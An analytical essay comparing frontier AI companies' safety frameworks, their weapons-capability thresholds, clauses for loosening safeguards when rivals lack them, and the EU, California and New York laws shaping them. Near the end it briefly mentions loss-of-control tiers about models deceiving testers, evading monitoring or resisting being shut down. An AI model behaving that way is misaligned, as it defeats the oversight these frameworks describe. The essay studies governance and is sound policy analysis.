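Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now have a threshold for a model that helps relatively weak attackers, though they reached it by different steps. In September 2023, Anthropic compared the risk of misuse with that from a search engine or textbook, without specifying who would be misusing the model. In its beta framework, OpenAI added a specific user, a person with basic training. OpenAI also mentioned textbooks and search engines, but these comparisons are so obvious that their appearance in both documents is little evidence of copying.

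Anthropic's threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds dates from its October 2024 policy, the edition the Forum links to. Six months later, OpenAI replaced "basic training in a relevant field" with "a basic relevant technical background", which reads like a blend of its old wording and Anthropic's. OpenAI also began to measure a model's help against a fixed past year, as Anthropic does, but it chose 2021 and Anthropic had chosen 2023.

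OpenAI certainly knew Anthropic's text by then. It thanked "industry peers" without naming any, but two footnotes in version 2 of its framework mention Anthropic and Meta. In one, OpenAI notes that its adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In the other, it says that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Companies seldom acknowledge a rival's influence on a specific feature, but OpenAI did so for Meta and came close for Anthropic.

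These footnotes don't cover the weapons thresholds, but they make it more likely that OpenAI had Anthropic's policy in mind when it reworded its own thresholds. Each company may have borrowed from the other, since OpenAI was the first of the two to publish a threshold for people with basic training, and Anthropic may have had OpenAI's beta in mind in 2024.

Google DeepMind fits this account poorly. It describes attackers by their resources, not their training, so it would count a skilled biologist with no money as low-resourced, but not a wealthy amateur. Version 3.0 widened the group to "low to medium resourced actors" and still left out expertise. All three leading companies worry about weaker attackers, but only the other two define weakness by what a person knows.

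The underlying concern is older than any of the frameworks. The Forum cites similar discussions in the research literature, including a paper by Sandbrink from June 2023, three months before Anthropic's first policy. METR had also used the example of a model guiding a would-be terrorist. Any biosecurity specialist a company consulted in 2023 would probably have raised this danger, because language models are good at explaining difficult procedures to beginners.

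Companies outside the Forum raised the same concern. In July 2024, before the Forum had published a guide to frameworks, Magic set a threshold for models that would let a non-expert make a known dangerous agent or an expert make a novel one. G42 drew almost the same distinction in February 2025. Its phrase "only introductory biology experience" is close to OpenAI's example of an introductory biology course. G42 may have borrowed that detail, perhaps through SaferAI, which helped it write its framework.

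Shared expert advice thus best explains why so many companies have a threshold of this kind. It doesn't explain the closest similarities in wording, such as those between Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of a person's background, which probably come from the companies reading one another's frameworks.

### Whether the Forum led or recorded

The Forum openly wants its members' practices to become more alike. Introducing its technical reports in April 2025, it wrote that companies increasingly agreed on the broad structure of frameworks but still varied significantly in how they carried them out. It argued that harmonising the details would set clearer expectations and let outsiders compare one company's assurances with another's. But its publications since the November 2024 guide have tended to follow what members had already done.

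On 7 February 2025 it published *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares four ways to set a threshold:

- Compute thresholds, based on the computing power used in training, are easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computing.
- Risk thresholds set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators can do this because they have data on past failures, which AI developers mostly lack.
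- Capability thresholds are less direct than risk thresholds but easier to measure, and a better guide to danger than computing power.
- Outcome-based thresholds start from a catastrophe and ask whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about.

The Forum noted that capability thresholds were already the most common type. For outcome-based thresholds, it cited Meta's announcement of its approach, which was four days old. The Forum may have added the passage quickly, or Meta may have shared its approach with the other members beforehand. Either way, the Forum was recording Meta's idea. The paper also came too late to influence the frameworks members published that month very much, unless they had seen drafts.

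The biosafety brief of 12 May 2025 is an even clearer case. All six members had published frameworks by then, and OpenAI had revised its thresholds four weeks earlier. The brief can't have been the source of wording that companies had already published in February or April, though the Forum's earlier private discussions might have been.

Two members did not then adopt the Forum's summary in later editions of their frameworks. Microsoft kept its old weapons thresholds in February 2026, and in May 2026 OpenAI repeated its 2025 wording almost exactly in its Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind is a possible exception. The Forum had written that measuring the risk a model adds requires a comparison with other resources, and four months later Google's threshold included one. Google may have followed the Forum's advice, or it may have noticed that most of its rivals already specified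 a comparison.

In June 2025 the Forum published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a technical report it described as a survey of common practice. It lists features of the risks that belong in a framework: the model adds to the danger, the harm would be severe and large-scale, there is a credible route to that harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. Two months earlier OpenAI had required risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI had credited Meta for part of its list, and the Forum reports that Meta's framework emphasises "net new" outcomes. At least some of these ideas seem to have passed from Meta to OpenAI and then into the Forum's account of what its members agreed on.

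The Forum did introduce some terms of its own in the report. It calls a level of dangerous ability an "enabling capability threshold", and the test for whether safeguards have made a model safe enough an "acceptable training or deployment threshold". Microsoft cited the report in its next framework but used neither term. OpenAI's new 2026 document uses the term "risk tiers", which is closer to the language of the EU's Code of Practice.

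The Forum may have a better chance to lead the companies' frameworks with a more recent publication. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), dated 31 July, deals with AI agents that can operate specialised biological software. The Forum warns that the combination may have capabilities that tests of the agent or the software alone would miss. The concern isn't entirely new, since OpenAI's beta covered models connected to laboratory tools and G42 had promised to study biological design software. But the frameworks in the first table are mostly about people getting help from a model, so if later editions include thresholds for such combinations, that would be reasonable evidence of the Forum's influence.

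The Forum probably influenced published text most in the winter of 2024–25, when three members were writing their first frameworks and had its guide available. Even then, it seems to have supplied only headings and vocabulary, much of which came from the three members that had published first.

### A template that the companies write themselves

Unlike RAND's report, the Forum's papers are partly the work of the companies that use them. Microsoft says in its 2026 framework that it contributes to the Forum's briefs and reports and learns from them. OpenAI says it takes feedback from the Forum when deciding which risks to track. A member that adopts a phrase from a Forum paper may therefore be copying a rival, using a term all the members agreed on, or reusing its own wording.

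The biosafety brief raises the same difficulty as METR's reports, because its appendix lists the thresholds of all six members in one table. A company that revised its threshold after May 2025 could have copied a rival's wording from that table.

Members can also converge on less demanding practices. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat its deeper tests of a model at least every six months. In 2026 it switched to repeating them when the model's risks had materially changed, explaining in its change log that it was aligning with "emerging industry standards". Microsoft didn't identify the standards, which could be the Forum's or practices it saw in other companies' frameworks.

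Much of what members tell one another never becomes public. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its June report lists voluntary disclosure channels between developers as one way they discuss extreme risks. The biosafety brief mentions discussions with experts from universities, industry and government, but does not name them or identify who proposed which wording.

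Biology is also the field where companies have the best reason for secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three tiers for how widely to share test results, because publishing details of how a model could help an attacker might itself help attackers. Companies might leave the reasoning behind a threshold out of a published framework for the same reason.

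Private exchange can therefore make a company look as if it copied a rival when a specialist suggested the same phrase to both, or look independent when it had heard the rival's idea early and paraphrased it. The Microsoft comparison is less affected than the others because so many conditions match at the same grades, but even there the public record can't show who wrote them first.

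## The clause for loosening safeguards when rivals lack them

A competitor clause lets a company loosen its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones. A framework can work without such a clause, so finding one in several frameworks looks like a sign of imitation. Anthropic had a narrow version in September 2023 and a much broader one in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own six months later. But METR had publicly advised developers to include this kind of flexibility more than eighteen months before OpenAI did, so OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, even though the order of their frameworks suggests it.

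### METR's advice and Anthropic's first clause

METR worried that its proposed policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. It therefore suggested a clause that would let a developer continue scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks, and if it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

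These conditions would make the clause painful to use, because a company would have to admit that its own systems posed an immediate risk of catastrophe while asking governments to restrict them. METR expected developers to prioritise protective measures partly to avoid this.

Anthropic published its first policy a week before METR's post. METR was thinking of ordinary competitors, but Anthropic's clause covers an extreme emergency, for example one in which a rogue state is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance, called this a "narrow case".

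In the same document, Anthropic rejected the reasoning behind its later clause. Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline of existing risk, and would lower a model's safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it refused to count other companies' language models in that baseline, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". In its view, a catastrophic risk from a rival's model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

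Both texts probably came out of the same conversations, because METR had helped Anthropic write its policy, although the order of publication suggests that METR took the idea from Anthropic and widened it. The passage on rivals in METR's post probably dates from September 2023. METR edited the post on 26 October, but the paragraph it marked as changed concerns regulation. Even if the passage dates from October, METR published it almost a year before Anthropic broadened its clause.

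### The broader versions of 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced the emergency clause with a footnote that covers any frontier developer. The footnote applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because its models would add little risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, "including ours", and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

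Anthropic's changelog listed the changes the company considered most notable and said it was maintaining its commitment to adequate safeguards, but did not mention the new footnote. Outsiders still noticed it, and a comparison of the two versions on the forum page *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes it among the new material.

Anthropic still measured weapons risk mainly by comparing a model with the online resources of 2023, not with rivals' models. A rival's release therefore could not keep an Anthropic model below the risk threshold, but it could now reduce the safeguards Anthropic required for a model above it.

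OpenAI put its clause in a section headed "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area of capability, on three conditions:

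- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition is easiest to meet when the rival has no safeguards, because nearly any safeguard is more protective than none. The first condition also becomes easier to meet, since a would-be attacker could use the rival's model instead.

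The clause could let small increases in risk add up across companies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent, and that dropping a safeguard at OpenAI would add another 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI might reasonably decide that this was not a meaningful increase. But if five companies reasoned the same way, they would together add one percentage point, as much as the total risk before the rival's release.

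The clauses could also trigger one another. If OpenAI had lowered its safeguards in response to a third company, Anthropic could have counted OpenAI as a developer without equivalent safeguards and lowered its own. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's would slow this weakening, but Anthropic's footnote set no minimum.

### Comparing the conditions

METR's advice was public, so the fact that two companies have such a clause is weak evidence that one copied the other. The conditions in the clauses are more informative. The table includes Anthropic's 2026 policy, which replaced the footnote with rules for decisions that rely on marginal risk.

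| | METR, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk from others' scaling | Imminent global catastrophe caused by a "clearly bad actor" | Rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Confirmed rival system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards | High industry-wide risk, and a decision that relies partly on marginal risk |
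| Governments | Exhaust other avenues first; keep seeking limits on everyone | Consult them | Make the case for US regulation | No condition | Report efforts to encourage regulation |
| Openness | Tell employees, board and authorities | Make the case publicly where possible | Publish the changed policy | Acknowledge the change publicly | Publish the reasoning, with redactions |
| Admission about its own models | Scaling is no longer safe | None | They contribute to the overall risk | None | Some pose significant risk in absolute terms |
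| Limit on loosening | Continued rigorous testing | None specified | None specified | No meaningful increase in risk; stay above the rival | Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons stay in place |

Anthropic's 2024 footnote is much closer to METR's advice than Anthropic's 2023 clause was. METR wanted developers to acknowledge risks from AI systems, "including their own", and to advocate "regulatory action". Anthropic used almost the same words for the first point and the same phrase for the second. METR very likely supplied these conditions, given its earlier role in the policy, but Anthropic softened them. METR wanted developers to exhaust advocacy before loosening safeguards, while the footnote lets Anthropic do both at the same time. It also doesn't require Anthropic to state that its scaling is unsafe.

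OpenAI's conditions do not closely resemble either text. OpenAI kept METR's principle of openness, but it would acknowledge only that it had adjusted its safeguards, not the level of danger, and it included no duty to approach governments. It also added a ban on lowering its safeguards to the rival's level.

The trigger is better evidence of borrowing. Anthropic and OpenAI would each consider loosening safeguards if a rival reached one of the company's own thresholds without similar safeguards, and both justify this by saying it would add little risk. METR's passage has neither feature. OpenAI also knew Anthropic's updated policy. It acknowledged that its own reports resemble Anthropic's, which first appeared in version 2.0 of that policy, the same edition as the footnote.

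OpenAI probably had Anthropic's footnote in mind, though the evidence is weaker than for Microsoft's weapons thresholds. A company that applied METR's advice to a framework built on thresholds could easily have written the same trigger without the footnote.

Both companies also left out METR's two hardest requirements, to exhaust the alternatives and to declare that scaling is no longer safe. This shared omission is not a good sign of copying because it has another obvious explanation. Any company's lawyers would want to avoid promising to declare its own products unsafe.

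### Google DeepMind and Meta

When it published version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's security measures have much less social value if others don't adopt them. It concluded that developers should work together on stronger security and common standards. In version 3.0, Google made a similar point about certain mitigations, and it kept that sentence in version 3.1.

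The same premise can also support a competitor clause, because a company has less reason to adopt a safeguard alone if it achieves little unless everyone adopts it. Google has less need of a separate exception because it presents its security levels as recommendations, which bind it less than promises would.

Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe could have a similar effect. If a rival had already released a model that could enable the same catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Meta would not have to invoke an exception or announce that it was lowering its safeguards, because the rival's release would have changed the result of the test. This is an inference from Meta's wording, not an announced policy, but it means that counting only explicit clauses could understate how much companies allow for their rivals' behaviour.

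### Why government pressure explains little

The Seoul commitments don't call for a competitor clause, and their promise to halt has no exception based on what rivals do. But signatories set their own thresholds, so a company could raise one after a rival's release and still claim to be keeping its promise.

Shared pressure from governments is a poor explanation for why companies have similar clauses. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 calls for one, and both came after OpenAI's version. Drafts of the code were circulating when OpenAI wrote its clause, but a government that wants safeguards has little reason to request an exception to them.

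Competitive pressure is a much better explanation for the clause. Any company that promises to pause has to consider what happens if the others don't, and it can think of that without reading a rival's framework. Competitive pressure can explain why several companies wanted some flexibility, but not why Anthropic's conditions in 2024 were so close to METR's.

### Anthropic's rewrite in 2026

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic made the exception the normal arrangement by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, for models that could help make novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ones, but it lists security at around RAND's level 4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

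Google had already combined recommended security levels with an argument about collective action when Anthropic described its change as a response to "a collective action problem". The similarity is only slight evidence that Anthropic drew on Google's framework, because the term is standard in economics and METR had made the same basic argument in 2023.

Anthropic argued that if a responsible developer stopped alone, it would let careless rivals set the pace and lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Williams and Freund, another justification was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

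Williams and Freund explain that before the rewrite, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. A lack of information about rivals, which used to be a reason to keep strict safeguards, can now be a reason not to adopt them.

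Anthropic attached conditions to decisions that rely on marginal risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a Risk Report that covers:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its decision;
- the benefits of going ahead;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

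If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge models that pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution to those risks look small.

These rules are closer to METR's 2023 advice on disclosure than either of Anthropic's earlier clauses was. They cover employees, the board, the danger of the company's own models and its efforts to get regulation. This may be because Holden Karnofsky worked on both texts. But METR offered the clause as an exception to a promise to pause, and Anthropic no longer makes that promise.

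### The argument over the change

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first. They argue that Anthropic's promise to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to its reputation. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and they don't expect a published report of unacceptable risk to have the same effect. They report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because the promise had seemed more binding than it was, and they fault the company for not correcting that impression.

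Their main worry for the industry is imitation. If Anthropic, which published the first framework, calls its earlier commitments unrealistic, other companies may use this as an excuse to weaken their own, particularly those on pausing, without adding the reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause alone, and the 2024 footnote had already made its commitment conditional. By their account, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because it is better to be open about limits than to make a promise the company won't keep. Using the exception would also have given Anthropic a reason to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't.

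That incentive remains, since Anthropic can still justify a release by its marginal risk. Approval by the board and the trust may restrain the company, but Anthropic writes the analysis they approve. Williams and Freund also object that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seem to fall short of what its own argument calls for. METR wanted developers to exhaust such efforts before loosening any safeguards.

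The early evidence on imitation is mixed at most. Google tightened its security requirements in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's rewrite, the opposite of what Williams and Freund feared. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, announced in August, is a more direct test because OpenAI already had a competitor clause it could widen. But OpenAI responded to the Astra tests that month by adding precautions.

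### A commitment to match competitors

Anthropic's 2026 policy also contains commitments that work in the other direction. An appendix sets out three situations in which a competitor's position would lead Anthropic to do more:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
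| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily to delay |

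Neither of the first two commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it is roughly level with its competitors and even one of them lacks strong safeguards. That may well be the usual situation. The commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in the current version means models that meet the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations exists.

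In April 2026 Anthropic added, mostly as a clarification according to its changelog, that the appendix doesn't prevent it from being more cautious and that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Its November pause in general releases, meant to let safety measures keep up, fits this addition at least as well as it fits the commitments in the table.

The commitment to match a better safeguard, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", makes imitation part of its policy. Williams and Freund think it supports a "race to the top" and encourage other companies to make the same promise. The commitment has no capability threshold, so it could apply to ordinary safeguards now. For example, if a rival found a cheaper and more reliable way to stop users from getting help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to make a serious attempt to do as well. But Anthropic decides whether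 the improvement is significant and the cost comparable, and it would have little to match if the rival kept its methods secret.

Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for the four revisions between April and July 2026, and none of them is that a competitor had a better safeguard. This isn't strong evidence that the commitment has gone unused, because Anthropic could match a rival's safeguard without changing the policy's text. Such a match would be more likely to appear in a Risk Report. If the report named the competitor, it would be direct evidence that Anthropic had borrowed a working safeguard, but not that it had copied a framework's wording.

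## Legal duties to publish and report in the EU, California and New York

In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework because a new Californian law required one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was a separate, voluntary document, so the company was free to rewrite it in February 2026. Similar legal duties already apply in the EU, and New York's begin in January 2027. These laws put more pressure on companies than any earlier request or pledge because companies that ignore them risk a fine. But legislators had the companies' own frameworks in mind when they wrote the laws, so a feature that is now required may have come from one of the companies.

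### What each text requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet them, and companies that don't sign it can comply by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. These experts spent nine months on that part, with several rounds of feedback from AI companies, civil society and other experts, and assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

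California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a major amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California's main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and New York's are in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

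| | EU Code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
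| Framework | Full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days; public summary where necessary | Published, with permitted redactions | Same as California |
| Review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Same as California |
| Report on each model | To the AI Office by release; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Published by release | Same as California |
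| Risk from the company's own use | Part of the model report | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in immediate danger |
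| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Code is the most detailed of the three. A signatory must describe in its framework when it will run quick tests between full assessments, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it needs at each level of risk. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached. The company's report on each model must justify the decision to go ahead and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test.

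Most of this goes only to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary of their framework and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive material. In California, by contrast, a company must publish the framework itself, explain any redactions and keep the full text for five years. A company's public EU document may therefore be much shorter than the one regulators see, and two companies' full texts could be more or less alike than their public ones.

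SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, security for model weights and internal governance. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be. The law also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A company that makes strict commitments is therefore more exposed to violations than a competitor that promises very little, which gives lawyers a good reason to keep ambitious commitments out of the framework.

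The ten topics on California's list correspond only partly to the nine common elements METR found in company frameworks. METR's list has no separate headings for industry standards, third-party assessment, incidents or internal use. California's list omits METR's elements on halting development and on eliciting a model's full capabilities. California requires a company to describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself, but the company need not promise to stop. Signatories to the Code do promise to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves what is acceptable but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to raise the limit just before a release.

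### A law copied from another law

New York's law lists the same ten topics as California's, in the same order and almost the same words. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. The legislators' statements of intent also nearly match. Both say that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", though New York changed the "but" before this clause to "and".

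No two company frameworks match as closely as the California and New York laws, and the reason for the laws' similarity is public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and amendments addressed her concerns by aligning it with California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scopes of the two laws identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. New York added requirements that large developers file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years and help pay for a new office, which can also write further rules.

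Galton's problem therefore applies to laws as well as to companies. The California and New York laws agree on ten topics, but this agreement is closer to one judgement than to two independent ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, finds four elements common to the state laws and international frameworks it compares: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Those frameworks include the Seoul commitments, so some of this agreement may also come from a common source.

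Congress may replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The November midterm elections did not settle the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

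A U.S. federal law might change who enforces company frameworks more than it changes their design. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that one draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the laws of California and New York and a bill in Illinois. The draft would set penalties of up to $1 million a day. The *Frontier Act*, a House of Representatives bill from July 2026, also uses California's term "frontier AI framework". Under it, licensed outside organisations would assess the frameworks of very large developers.

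### Who signed the Code

Because companies could choose whether to sign the Code, it allows a comparison that SB 53 does not. The list that the European Commission (2025) published in early August 2025 includes seven of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared:

| Position in August 2025 | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
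| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

Meta announced in July that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter that covers safety frameworks, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

There is little sign that signing the Code quickly changed companies' frameworks in late 2025. In December, METR was still quoting the first edition of the frameworks from both Meta, which had not signed, and Cohere, which had. Cohere's still had no capability thresholds. xAI published its final framework in August, within weeks of signing. Its numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, fit the Code's call for measurable thresholds, but xAI had already relied heavily on benchmark scores in its February draft, months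 before the Code was final. The clearest candidate for an effect of the Code is the new version Google published in September, which included harmful manipulation among its risks.

Mistral signed the whole Code and had promised a framework at Seoul, but that December METR still listed it as not having published one. This does not necessarily breach the Code, which has no general requirement to publish a framework in full.

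The comparison is not a fair test of the Code's eventual influence. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules, Cohere may not have had a model large enough to be covered, and any signatory may have given the AI Office a fuller document than it published. The comparison is even less useful after December 2025, because SB 53 applies to Meta and xAI as well as Anthropic if their models and revenue exceed its thresholds.

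### OpenAI's compliance document, heading by heading

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the Code. Its headings can be compared with both the law and the Code.

| OpenAI's heading | Nearest part of the Code | Nearest part of SB 53 |
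|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk identification | Systemic risk identification | Definition of catastrophic risk |
| Systemic risk analysis | Systemic risk analysis | Assessing thresholds |
| Systemic risk acceptance determination | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Reviewing assessments before deployment |
| Risk tiers | Systemic risk tiers | Thresholds, which may have several tiers |
| Safety mitigations | Safety mitigations | Applying mitigations |
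| Critical safety incident identification and response | Serious incident reporting | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents |
| Security risk management | Security mitigations | Securing unreleased weights |
| Model reporting | Model Reports | Transparency reports |
| Input from external experts | Input from external actors | Using third parties |
| Allocation of responsibility for risk management | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Internal governance |
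| Framework change management | Updating the framework | Revisiting and updating the framework |

Four of the eleven headings are identical to the Code's, and the first three follow the Code's order. OpenAI switched to California's term for incidents. California's topics of industry standards and internal use have no headings of their own, though the introduction mentions both.

OpenAI's definitions are just as close to the legal texts. The company describes the risk of cyber offence with the same four examples as the Code: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. Its definition of loss of control starts with the Code's words about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", then adds language from the American state laws about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This combination shows fairly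 clearly that the writers worked from both the Code and the state laws.

OpenAI could also have used a template. In August 2025, METR (2025) released an example framework into the public domain, based "primarily" on the Code's safety chapter and "secondarily" on METR's own *Common Elements*. The example also moves from risk identification to analysis to acceptance. But its headings omit the word "systemic", which OpenAI keeps, and it has separate headings, which OpenAI lacks, for forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers and for models that are no riskier than earlier ones. OpenAI therefore most likely worked directly from the Code. A company that did use METR's template would still adopt the Code's structure, along with some features of its rivals' frameworks.

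OpenAI copied some obligations in weaker form. The Code requires signatories to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report that often. California and New York count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. OpenAI uses the same numbers but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries, though as part of a wider definition. These changes look like the work of lawyers adapting a text to their client, and OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document.

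### The voluntary frameworks beside them

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas instead of the compliance document's four, and has two levels instead of three tiers. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far above the compliance document's threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

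OpenAI took the headings, list of risks and legal definitions in its compliance document from the law. The most important technical content, the capability thresholds, came from the voluntary framework, where OpenAI had set them itself. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of April 2025 almost exactly. Tier 3 for cyber offence is likewise the old Critical threshold.

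OpenAI had to write more new text where its voluntary framework had no scale to reuse. Its tiers for loss of control describe how well a model can work alone, deceive its testers and evade monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except in the area of AI self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially. The loss-of-control tiers are better evidence of legal pressure than the weapons tiers, which OpenAI had published before either law required them.

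Anthropic made a similar division earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It also describes safeguards, security for model weights, responses to incidents and a tiered system for evaluating capabilities.

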